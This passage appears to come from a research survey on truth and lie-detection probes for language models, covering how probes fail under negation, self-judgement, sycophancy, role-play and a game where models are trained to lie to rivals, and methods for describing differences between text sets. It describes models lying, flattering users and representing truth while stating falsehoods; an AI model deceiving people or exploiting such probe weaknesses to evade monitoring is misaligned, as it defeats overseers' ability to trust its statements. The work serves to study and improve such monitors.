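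Training on negated statements as well can remove the fault. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect language models, estimated the general direction from statements about cities and Spanish translations, half of them negated. In the model Qwen3-32B, this direction had an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. But in a 2023 critique, Levinstein and Herrmann found that some earlier probes failed on negated statements even with negated examples in the training data, as recounted in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024).

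If we compared an affirmative-only probe from layer 7 with a probe that handles negation correctly, nearly all the statements they disagreed on would be negated. "Contains a negation" would clearly separate the disagreement set from the agreement set. It would not separate the two halves of the disagreement set, since one would contain the true negated statements and the other the false ones.

Counting causes a different kind of failure. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". On similar statements about five cities, it had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. A score near 0.5 means the probe does little better than chance, whereas a probe that consistently reversed true and false would score well below 0.5.

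"Requires counting three or more items" describes this case better than "is about counting". The researchers needed an extra experiment with lists of different lengths to find this. Performance drops as soon as a list has three cities and hardly changes after that. With two cities, a model may be able to check each one separately without counting. The phrase "Exactly 2 of the following cities" does not predict which statements cause trouble, because it appears in statements about two cities and about five.

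### The model's verdict on its own answer

Some disagreements depend on a property that readers cannot see in the text. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that probes meant to detect correct answers may instead detect whether the model would judge its own answer correct.

Lu collected answers to maths problems and to questions about film actors from four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered every question eight times, and Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, taking one of each. After recording the activation at the end of the answer, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Only pairs with clear verdicts on both answers, meaning a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3, stayed in the data. This gives four types of response:

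| | Model later answers "Yes" | Model later answers "No" |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | right, endorsed (RE) | right, rejected (RR) |
| **Answer is wrong** | wrong, endorsed (WE) | wrong, rejected (WR) |

Correctness and the model's verdict usually agree, so most responses are either right and endorsed by the model (RE) or wrong and rejected (WR). These cannot show which of the two a probe detects, but right responses that the model rejects (RR) and wrong ones that it endorses (WE) can. A probe for correctness should rank RR above WE, while a probe for the verdict should rank WE above RR.

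Lu first tried the simplest truth direction, the average activation of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Lu tested it on four models, training on maths and testing on films, then the reverse. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model had endorsed above right answers that it had rejected. The probability of this ordering ranged from 0.567 to 0.874. The direction was following the model's verdict, even though Lu had fitted it only to correctness labels.

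To separate the two influences, Lu computed a direction for each, using the average activation *μ* of each response type:

$$W_J = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{RE}-\mu_{RR}) + (\mu_{WE}-\mu_{WR})\big]$$

$$W_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{RE}-\mu_{WE}) + (\mu_{RR}-\mu_{WR})\big]$$

These are called factorial directions, because each one measures the effect of one factor while averaging over the other. *W*<sub>J</sub> is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, computed separately for right and wrong answers and then averaged. *W*<sub>C</sub> is the difference between right and wrong answers, computed separately for endorsed and rejected answers and then averaged.

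The two directions add up to *μ*<sub>RE</sub> − *μ*<sub>WR</sub>, which is what a probe would learn from cases where correctness and verdict agree. On the conflicting cases, this combined direction gives WE a higher average score than RR by |*W*<sub>J</sub>|² − |*W*<sub>C</sub>|². The calculation is the same as for negation. The probe adds two signals that agreed in training, and when they conflict, the longer vector determines which group scores higher on average.

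The verdict direction transferred well between topics. In the eight tests, it ranked conflicting cases by the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction ranked them by correctness with an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441, so in every test it tended to rank incorrect cases above correct ones. Both results were similar on two multiple-choice benchmarks that were not used to fit the directions.

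The formulas allow a direction designed to isolate correctness to do worse than guessing. On the correctness direction *W*<sub>C</sub>, the average score for RR minus the average for WE is |*W*<sub>C</sub>|² − *W*<sub>C</sub> · *W*<sub>J</sub>, which is negative if *W*<sub>C</sub> points strongly enough along the verdict direction *W*<sub>J</sub>. This could happen if, even among the answers it endorses, the model is more certain about right ones than wrong ones, because some of the verdict signal would then end up in the correctness direction. The explanation applies only when training and test data come from the same topic, but even there seven of the eight correctness scores were below chance.

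The result held after adjusting for the length of the answer and the probability the model assigned to its words. But Lu kept only the clear verdicts, and only questions that a model gets right some of the time, so the study doesn't show how common these conflicts are in ordinary use. A probe fitted in another way might also do better than these averages.

The description here would be "the model would call this answer correct". We can check it by asking the model, but not by reading the answer. Someone who had only the two halves would see right answers in one and wrong answers in the other, but not which answers the model had endorsed. They might find a proxy for the model's endorsement, such as wrong answers naming more famous actors.

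### The answer the task calls for

In Jayabahu's game, a model should tell the truth about a secret bit to an ally and lie about it to a rival. The confusion here is between the truth and the answer the task prescribes. Most of the experiments used models that were trained with rewards to play the game. In Jayabahu's tests, one of these models, based on Gemma-2-9B, lied in every conversation with a rival.

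Probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations at the model's final layer. But probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the true bit when lying.

In conversations with a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so a probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. A probe that scores 0.006 for the truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A score this low for the truth means that the probe has detected the prescribed answer. The one-line description of where the two probes disagree is "the speaker is a rival".

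This description doesn't apply to every model that plays the game. Two models learned to always give rivals the same answer, whatever the bit was, so about half of their answers to rivals were lies. Their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival conversations, so most of the disagreement was gone. A description of the disputed texts for one model may therefore not apply to another model with the same task.

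The perfect scores also call for caution, for two reasons. The probes trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, which may account for part of the gain. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed the second concern with a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In that version, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas the probe could read the bit by layer 4 when the prompt stated it.

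### Pressure from the user

Ying and colleagues tested how far probes carry over between five types of truth:

- **definitional:** "A triangle has three sides"
- **empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- **logical:** statements that follow from an inference
- **fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- **ethical:** whether an action is generally recognised as right

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these did well on the others. The same probes barely beat chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, in two situations that involve the user's expectations.

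One of them was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's. To build this dataset, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding an invented biography of the user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, and the answer this user supposedly favoured. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. The researchers labelled each switch a "lie" and paired it with an honest case that had the same question and biography, but in which the user favoured the model's original answer.

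The model therefore agrees with the user in both cases, and only its original answer shows which case is the lie. A description such as "an expert user has already proposed this answer" would identify the conversations where an ordinary truth probe fails, but not which of them contain lies. A reader who can't answer the science question couldn't tell either.

The other difficult situation was what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying. They put the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before a list of true and false statements. Since the user now expects falsehoods, the researchers counted the true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would score 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score 1. The actual score was about 0.55, which matches neither. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on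 the five ordinary types, so its judgments there were partly reversed.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, so these failures don't mean that the model lacks a shared truth direction. But Ying and colleagues also found directions that are accurate for one kind of truth and close to chance for all the others. Two probes can therefore both do very well on fiction, for example, and have little in common elsewhere.

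Part of the disagreement seems to come from the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes for ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before that training and 0.62 after it. In the 8-billion-parameter version, their AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. So two probes that agree on one version of a model might disagree on the next.

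### Role-play

Role-play creates a similar problem because a false statement can be the right thing for the character to say. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. They collected 8,916 responses, half from these characters and half from the ordinary assistant answering the same questions. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says.

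Most of the earlier probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B scored well at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with a role-play prompt and every true answer with a normal one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers removed this shortcut by placing true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. Several probes then did much worse, and some fell below chance.

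To find out why, they built three more tests in which the true answer lacks some property that usually goes with truth:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer the more probable one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays a character who privately believes the false answer, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", with no instruction to express it.
- **Compliance:** only the false answer follows a formatting instruction. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

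All the earlier probes did poorly on at least one test. The compliance test was the hardest, and all but one of the probes scored below chance on it. The exception was a probe whose answers tended to be reversed on the other tests.

| Probe, on Llama 3.3 70B | Separate prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
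| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe reads the model's activations at its reply to that question, which follows each answer. The DolusChat probe was trained on a large collection of paired truthful and dishonest replies. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe and trained it on simple facts and on questions the model is instructed to answer wrongly. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because that training data separates truth from compliance. The improvement under role-play is better evidence that these properties matter.

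But compliance doesn't explain everything in the table. The "Did you lie?" and DolusChat probes perform almost equally when each answer has its own prompt, but only the "Did you lie?" probe's performance collapses when the prompts are the same. Both fail the compliance test, and DolusChat does worse on it. Both probes may do badly when the true answer disobeys the instructions, but that can't be the whole reason they disagree.

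These results also complicate the earlier finding by Sturgeon and colleagues that role-play barely changes a model's truth-probe scores. Sturgeon and colleagues supplied the false statements in the user's turns, whereas von Klinski and colleagues used statements the models had produced in character. Sturgeon and colleagues also found a second direction, nearly at right angles to their truth probe, that separates what people of a past era believed from what they would have rejected. They caution that their truth probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is.

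### Context and position

Some probes disagree because of the text around a statement. Schouten and colleagues gave models a claim by itself, then put another sentence in front of it. A relevant sentence should sometimes change the probe's score. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" makes it more likely that the children in a picture are wet. But the scores often changed even when the added sentence was unrelated or was random characters.

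The position of the lie matters too. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes generalized well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer conversations where the lie comes earlier. Adding the same phrase to the end of every conversation helped considerably. If two probes differed in this way, a good description of their disagreement would be "the false claim comes early in the conversation", whatever the claim is about.

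### Could someone find these descriptions from the texts?

In all these cases, researchers thought of the property first and then built a dataset to test it. They also had labels, so they could tell which probe was wrong. An automatic method for describing disagreements would start without a proposed property or labels. Rediscovering these properties would be a good test of such a method, but the cases provide no evidence that one could pass.

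Some faults would be much harder to rediscover than others. The table covers comparisons between a probe that has a given fault and one that doesn't.

| Description | Contrast that reveals it | What the reader must see |
|---|---|---|
| Is about a company | Disagreement against agreement | The text |
| Contains a negation | Disagreement against agreement | The text |
| The speaker is a rival | Disagreement against agreement | The prompt |
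| An expert user proposed this answer | Disagreement against agreement | The prompt |
| Breaks a formatting instruction | Half against half | The prompt and the answer |
| The model would call this answer correct | Half against half | The model's reply to a further question |

A method that compared only the two halves would miss the cases about companies, negation, rivals and expert users, where the halves differ mainly in which answers are right. Using only the disputed statements, without the prompts, would reveal little beyond the cases about companies and negation.

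The known cases are probably easier than typical ones. Many datasets use a fixed sentence pattern, and the property behind the disagreement often applies to every statement in one dataset and to none in another. In a natural collection of claims, that property would be mixed with differences in topic, length and difficulty. The list also contains only properties that somebody thought to test, which are likely to be easy to name.

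At least one disagreement still has no description. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the likelihood, persona-belief and compliance tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers shared the same role-play prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confusing properties they have not identified.

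## How can a language model describe the difference between two sets of text?

When nobody has a particular property in mind to test, a language model can read samples from two sets of text and suggest properties that seem more common in one of them, such as "is about a drug" or "denies that an effect exists". Many of these suggestions are wrong, so existing methods check them with some kind of counting.

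### Proposing and verifying

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, introduced the pattern that many later methods follow. They started by defining what makes a description good. Draw one text at random from each set, *x*₁ from the first and *x*₀ from the second. The score of a description *s* is

$$CA(s) = P(\text{people judge } x_1 \text{ to be more } s \text{ than } x_0)$$

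where *CA* stands for classification accuracy. A score of 1 means the description always picks out the text from the first set, and 0.5 means it is no help.

If each text either has a property or lacks it, and ties count as half, the property's score is 0.5 plus half the gap between the percentages of texts in the two sets that have it. In the running example, 70% of the claims in one half of the disagreement set are denials, against 5% in the other, so "denies that an effect exists" scores 0.825 between the halves. It scores only 0.59 when we compare the claims the probes disagree on with those they agree on. "Is about a drug" scores 0.5 in the first comparison and 0.825 in the second.

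We can't try every possible sentence as a description, and paying people to judge thousands of pairs is expensive. Zhong and colleagues therefore used one model, the proposer, to suggest descriptions from a few texts, and another, the verifier, to check each description on many texts.

Their proposer was GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI that could take only 2,048 tokens at a time. Each prompt contained five texts from each set and ended with the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Without restrictions, GPT-3 might continue with "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". That makes two claims, and the second is about a whole group, so nobody could check it on a single text. To prevent this, the researchers stopped the output at the first comma or full stop and blocked words such as "group".

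A real difference can easily fail to show up in five random texts. Denials make up 37.5% of the disagreement set and 20% of the agreement set, but if we draw five claims from each, the disagreement sample will contain no more denials than the agreement sample about 39% of the time. To get more representative samples, Zhong and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict which set each text came from, and ranked the texts by the model's confidence. They built ten prompts from the top 5% of texts, ten from the top 20% and ten from all of them. With two completions per prompt, this gave 60 candidate descriptions.

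This selection makes the most obvious difference clearer, but it can hide the others. In the example, a model could best tell disputed claims from agreed ones by topic, so the samples it classified most confidently would be nearly all drug claims on one side and nearly all materials claims on the other, whether or not they were denials.

The verifier was UnifiedQA, the question-answering model that also appeared in Roger's CCS experiments. It received two texts and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?", and then the same question with the texts swapped, in case it favoured one position. The score for a pair was

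$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(s, x_1, x_0) - V(s, x_0, x_1) + 1\big]$$

where *V* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A "yes" in the correct order only gives 1, a "yes" in the wrong order only gives 0, and the same answer both times gives 0.5. The researchers averaged this over 400 random pairs for each candidate and kept the five best.

They also trained both models for their tasks. They wrote 302 properties with GPT-3's help, such as "loves school" and "is written in first person", and had GPT-3 write texts with each property. Crowdworkers filtered out the texts that didn't fit. They then trained the proposer to identify a property from five texts that had it and five that didn't.

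For the main test, the researchers used 54 yes-or-no classification datasets for which people had already described the positive class in words. They compared each system's top five descriptions with these references, without knowing which system had produced which description.

| System | Tasks with a matching or close description |
|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, untuned, no re-ranking | 4 of 54 (7%) |
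| The same, with re-ranking by the verifier | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| Smaller GPT-3, tuned, with re-ranking | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| Largest GPT-3, tuned, with re-ranking | 41 of 54 (76%) |

The verifier accounted for much of the improvement, even with a weak proposer. A system that could only choose from the 302 training properties succeeded on 10 tasks, so the tuned models did more than repeat what they had memorised. But these datasets are easier to describe than a disagreement between probes. Each one had a description that people already knew, and a system got credit if any of its five attempts matched it.

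MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first or contradict it. Words like "not" and "never" are unusually common in the contradictions, and some models trained on MNLI predict a contradiction whenever one of these words appears. Zhong and colleagues gave their system only the second sentences from the two kinds of pair, and it returned "contains a negative statement". This result is especially relevant to truth probes because it is very similar to the negation pattern in our example.

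All 640 disputed claims would fit in a single prompt for a current model, but counting is still necessary. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) added ten texts that had odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. They asked a language model to read the collection and list any correlations. When they shuffled the order of the texts, the model found different planted combinations. Newer models may be more consistent, but their estimates of what is common in a long list would still be guesses.

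### Stating a goal

Two sets of text usually differ in many ways, and the biggest difference may be of no interest. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore added a goal to the proposer's prompt, describing how the two sets came about, who is asking, and what kind of difference that person wants to understand. They called the task D5. They also split each set into an exploration part, which the system could read, and a validation part, which they reserved for checking its output.

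The D5 system keeps prompting the proposer with different samples until it has 60 descriptions. Its verifier checks one text at a time instead of a pair. Each description's score is the share of texts in the first set that fit it minus the share in the second. For yes-or-no properties, this score measures the same thing as the earlier one, so a gap of 65 percentage points corresponds to a classification accuracy of 0.825.

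To test whether goals help, the researchers built 300 artificial problems in which the two sets differed in two ways. For example, one set might be entirely in English and mostly about sports, and the other entirely in French and mostly about art. If the goal asked about topic, the language difference was a distractor. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system's top description was right 27% of the time with the goal and 15% without it. Without the verifier, these figures fell to 8% and 5%. On real problems, the researchers used an older proposer and rated 79% of its suggestions as relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52% when it didn't.

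The 27% is low partly because only the top description counted. The re-ranking may also have lowered it by favoring the distractor, which always separated the two sets completely, while the difference described in the goal could be weaker. If even one of the 60 suggestions was about language, a verifier that ranks only by separation would tend to put it first.

A goal can also steer the proposer away from the pattern that matters. Suppose someone compares the two halves of the disagreement set with this prompt:

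> Set 1 contains claims that probe A classifies as true and probe B as false. Set 2 contains the reverse. I want to understand how the two sets differ in subject. List properties that are more common in Set 1.

Likely outputs are "is about a drug" and "mentions a disease". The verifier would reject the first because 90% of each half is about drugs. The person might then conclude that the halves have no describable difference. If the goal were to describe differences in wording instead of subject, the output would probably include "denies that an effect exists".

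Asking a language model why probe B is wrong assumes the answer to the question we are trying to settle. Asking which set is more truthful would invite descriptions such as "makes more accurate claims", which readers can't check. It is safer to run the comparison with several goals, including one that asks for any difference. Some of the other goals can be based on the known faults, and ask about wording, who is speaking, whether a text follows instructions, and where in a conversation a claim appears.

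Zhong and colleagues also tried a comparison very close to ours. They trained one model on MNLI and another on SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions. Using MNLI's labels, they collected the examples that only the first model got right and those that only the second got right. According to crowdworkers, one set "has an informal tone, such as slang or colloquial speech" more often than the other, by 8 percentage points.

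The paper attributes the informal tone to the set where the SNLI model was right. But it explains the result by suggesting that MNLI's wider range of genres helped the MNLI model with informal text, which would put the informal text in the other set. This may just be a slip in the write-up, but when comparing two probes, attaching a description to the wrong set could lead people to distrust the wrong probe.

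### Listing differences and clustering them

In the original method, each suggestion comes from one small batch of texts. A newer family of methods asks for differences hundreds of times and looks for those that keep coming up. Researchers have mostly used it for model diffing, which means finding differences in the behaviour of two language models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a version with four steps:

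1. For each of 1,000 user prompts, a language model reads the two models' responses and lists the differences between them, noting which response has more of each property.
2. A program replaces the names of the models with a neutral placeholder, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" look the same. It then converts each difference into a vector and groups similar vectors into clusters.
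3. A language model summarises each cluster as one description, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program restores the names and counts which model the differences in each cluster point to. It drops a cluster if less than 65% of them point to the same model.

In model diffing, the texts come in natural pairs, because both models answer the same prompt. Disputed claims don't, since both probes read the same claim and the claim belongs to only one half. We would have to make up pairs, either at random or by matching claims on topic and length. A prompt for comparing the halves could look like this:

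> Claim 1: This compound does not bind to the receptor.
> Claim 2: This compound slows tumour growth in mice.
> List the ways these claims differ. For each one, state which claim has more of the property.

A plausible response is "Claim 1 denies an effect; Claim 2 is about cancer; Claim 2 mentions an animal". The remark about cancer is probably specific to this pair, but remarks about denial would recur across many pairs and form a cluster.

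For random pairs, we can calculate the result of the last step from the percentages in the example. When we compare the halves, only the first claim is a denial in 66.5% of pairs, and only the second is in 1.5%. So 98% of the differences in the denial cluster would point to the same half, assuming the model notices all of them. The table gives this figure for all three contrasts. For the matched contrast, we pair each disputed claim with an agreed claim on the same topic, taken from a group with the same mix of topics.

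| Contrast | "Is about a drug" | "Denies an effect" | Descriptions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement against agreement | 96% | 71% | both |
| Half against half | 50% | 98% | "denies an effect" |
| Disagreement against agreement, matched by topic | no differences | about 55% | neither |

The last row gives the right result for this example. When the two sets are matched on topic, denials are only slightly more common among disputed claims. A proposer without a counting step would still have produced a list of confidently worded differences.

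### Comparing texts by their features

The other family of methods does the counting before a language model suggests anything. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a vector as a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. Nobody specifies the features in advance, but many of them match recognisable ideas, such as mentions of dogs. Running the autoencoder on a text shows which features are present.

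Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a method of this kind, called HypotheSAEs, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They first turned each text into an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, and trained a sparse autoencoder with roughly a thousand features on these embeddings. They then fitted a regression to predict an outcome from the features, with a penalty that forced most weights to zero so that only a chosen number of features remained. For each remaining feature, they showed a language model ten texts that activated it strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and asked what property distinguished the two groups. They did this three times per feature and kept the description that best matched the feature's activations on 200 other texts.

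A feature might predict the outcome well but have a poor name. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can hurt. Let *Y* be 1 for texts in the first set and 0 for texts in the second, let *Z* indicate whether the feature is active, and let *Ẑ* indicate whether the named property is present. They measured how well either one separates the sets by

$$S(Z) = \big|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

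and showed that

$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min\big(P(\hat Z=0),\,P(Z=0)\big)}$$

Precision here is how often the feature is active when the property is present, and recall is how often the property is present when the feature is active.

For example, suppose a feature is active on claims that contain "does not". It is active on 195 of the 320 claims in one half and 13 of the 320 in the other, so *S*(*Z*) is 0.65. A language model names it "denies that an effect exists". All 208 claims on which the feature is active are denials, so recall is 1. But there are 240 denials in total, and the other 32 use different wording, such as "fails to slow". Precision is therefore 0.87, *δ* is 0.21, and the named property must score at least 0.43. It actually scores 0.69, which is higher than the feature's score. The guarantee is loose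 here because denials are common. For rare properties the denominator is close to 1, so the guarantee is tighter.

Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on news headlines and their click rates, restaurant reviews and their star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress and the speaker's party. They generated 20 descriptions for each dataset. On new texts, 45 of the 60 descriptions were statistically significant predictors of the outcome when tested together with the others from the same dataset, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. The two rivals that relied most on language models took more than nine hours each and cost $69.92 and $11.02, even though they used less than a fifth of the speeches.

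The data-analysis toolkit by Jiang and colleagues takes a different approach that may suit probes better. It passes each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and applies a ready-made sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features to the activations for each token. A feature counts as present if it is active anywhere in the text. The toolkit then subtracts each feature's frequency in one set from its frequency in the other, and a language model names the features with the largest differences.

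Because these features come from a model's activations, they can capture how a text is written as well as its topic. When the researchers searched a collection for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about such loops, while the sparse autoencoder returned one that repeated itself.

They checked the method on movie descriptions with known genres and on answers a model had written in different tones. The top features scored an average of 0.75 on the movie descriptions and 0.8 on the answers, where 1 means they state the known difference and 0.5 means they are related to it. They also compared the newer chat model Grok-4 with nine others and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often. Two methods that used only language models found smaller differences on average and cost two to eight times as much.

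The naming prompt for our claims could be:

> The claims in List 1 activate a feature and the claims in List 2 do not. Name a property that is present in List 1 and absent from List 2.

Plausible results for the three contrasts are:

| Contrast | Name of the feature with the largest gap | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement against agreement | "mentions a medicine" | 86% and 22% |
| Half against half | "contains 'does not' before a verb" | 61% and 4% |
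| Disagreement against agreement, matched by topic | "contains 'does not' before a verb" | 33% and 29% |

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, also included information about the models' performance in the vectors. The resulting features mark where one language model outperforms another, such as on "were" in phrases like "if you were". We could include the two probes' scores in the same way. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is closer to our problem in another way, because it relates features to the predictions and errors of a text classifier, and a probe is a classifier. But it describes a visual tool for people to explore, not a method that writes descriptions automatically.

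### Which family works better?

Kempf and colleagues compared the two families directly, using their own clustering pipeline and an adapted version of Jiang and colleagues' toolkit. They measured each description's frequency and accuracy on 500 new prompts. Frequency is how often the behaviour appears in at least one of the two responses, and accuracy is how often the behaviour, when it appears, indicates the right model.

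It is useful to report how often a behaviour appears separately from how often it points to the right model, because very different behaviours can have the same classification accuracy. By the 2022 measure, a behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model has an accuracy of 0.55, counting the other pairs as ties. A behaviour that appears in every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time has the same accuracy, even though it is hardly better than chance and the rarer one identifies a specific group of texts.

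The first test compared a model trained to give risky financial advice with the original model. Both methods detected that the trained model gave harmful advice. The clustering method described the advice as "unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This description was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts. One description from the sparse autoencoder covered 17.2% of prompts with 96.5% accuracy, but another mixed the harmful advice with a greater use of connecting words like "as" and "or". Only the clustering method detected that the trained model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

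In the second test, the researchers had trained a model to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method found this. The follow-up analysis suggests that the prompts were the reason. Only 57 of the 1,000 were likely to bring out the assumption, and even on those, fewer than 7% of responses showed it. Similarly, if hardly any of our 10,000 claims were negated, even a severe problem with how a probe handles negation would be very hard to detect.

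The third test compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The clustering method described the tables as a way to organise information, while the sparse autoencoder's description mentioned the pipe and hyphen characters used to draw them.

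Across the three tests, the methods were similar in accuracy and frequency, although the sparse autoencoder was more accurate on the Gemini versions, at 72% against 63%. The clearest difference was that the clustering method produced more abstract descriptions, averaging between 3.8 and 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with between 2.4 and 3.5 for the sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also reports that the methods match on many dimensions and that the one based on language models produces more abstract descriptions.

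For two probes, it seems worth running both methods. The description "denies that an effect exists" is easier for people to judge than "contains 'does not' before a verb", but the second may be closer to what a faulty probe responds to. The two also lead to different predictions about a claim like "this coating fails to slow corrosion", which fits only the first.

Jiang and colleagues had given the sparse autoencoder only the responses. In another change to the method, Kempf and colleagues included the prompts, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?". Describing the probes' disagreements about rivals or expert users would also require including the prompts.

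### When the disagreement has several causes

All these methods work best if one property explains most of the disagreement. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that one short sentence may not capture a difference that has many aspects. Two probes could easily disagree about some claims for one reason and about others for a different reason.

Suppose the denials explain most disputes about drugs, but the 64 disputed claims about materials have another cause. Of the 32 materials claims that A classifies as true and B as false, 28 give an exact measurement, compared with 4 of the 32 in the other half, a gap of 75 percentage points. But if 29 of the 288 drug claims in each half also give a measurement, the overall shares are only 18% and 10%. A proposer that sees five claims from each half would probably not notice the difference, and a verifier would rank it far below the denials.

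Sometimes the causes cancel out completely. In a set with equal numbers of drug and materials claims, the word "may" could make A more likely than B to answer "true" about drugs and less likely about materials. If "may" appears in 60% of one half and 20% of the other for drugs, and the reverse for materials, it appears in 40% of each half overall. The clustering pipeline would find many differences involving "may", but with random pairs, the word would be more common in the first half in only 50% of them, so the pipeline's 65% rule would discard a real pattern.

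Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, adapted HypotheSAEs to address both problems. To handle rare topics, they subtracted each topic's average from the features and labels, so that the regression compared texts only with others on the same topic. They also gave texts on rare topics more weight. To handle reversals, they added a separate term for each combination of feature and topic, so that a feature could raise the predicted label on one topic and lower it on another.

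They tested these changes on summaries of bills from the US Congress, using sets with planted differences. When the relevant topics were rarest in one of the sets, the reweighted method scored 0.73 for matching the planted descriptions, where 1 means the descriptions are the same and 0.5 means they are related. The ordinary regression scored 0.39, and a language model that was told which topics mattered scored 0.06. In another test, the differences reversed between two time periods, and only the method with the combination terms recovered them. But that method did no better than the ordinary regression on rare topics, so a user would have to know which problem they had or try both methods.

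The researcher also has to name the topics or time periods in advance. If nobody knows which groups matter, we can cluster the disputed claims first and then compare the halves within each cluster. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that compares two versions of a language model this way. It clusters the prompts, writes one description for each cluster and then tests the descriptions. The pipeline by Kempf and colleagues instead mixes all the prompts and clusters the differences afterwards. Clustering first can reveal a difference that reverses from one group to another, as long as the clusters match those groups.

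Grouping texts by the right property can be hard. Jiang and colleagues wanted to cluster 1,000 solutions to school maths problems by style of reasoning. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time, and so did an embedding model explicitly instructed to group by reasoning. The researchers succeeded only when they kept just the sparse-autoencoder features whose names related to step-by-step reasoning. One cluster then contained solutions built around "first" and "then", and another contained solutions that used "so" and "since".

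In our first example, clustering by subject would work because the second cause affects only materials claims. If the second cause were a style of wording found in both topics, clustering by subject would split up the affected claims and make the cause harder to see. Trying several clusterings would help, but each one leaves fewer claims per comparison. With 32 materials claims in each half, a few coincidences could look like a pattern, so descriptions found this way especially need testing on claims that weren't used to find them.

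## How can the difference between two probe directions be put into words?

The methods so far start from texts that two probes sort differently, but we can also start from the probes themselves. In the running example, A and B are both lists of 4,096 weights, and subtracting one list from the other gives a vector that determines how their scores differ on any claim. Researchers have several tools for turning vectors from inside a language model into words, and these tools might pick up properties that readers can't see in a text, such as whether the model would call its own answer correct. But researchers built most of them for activations rather than probe directions.

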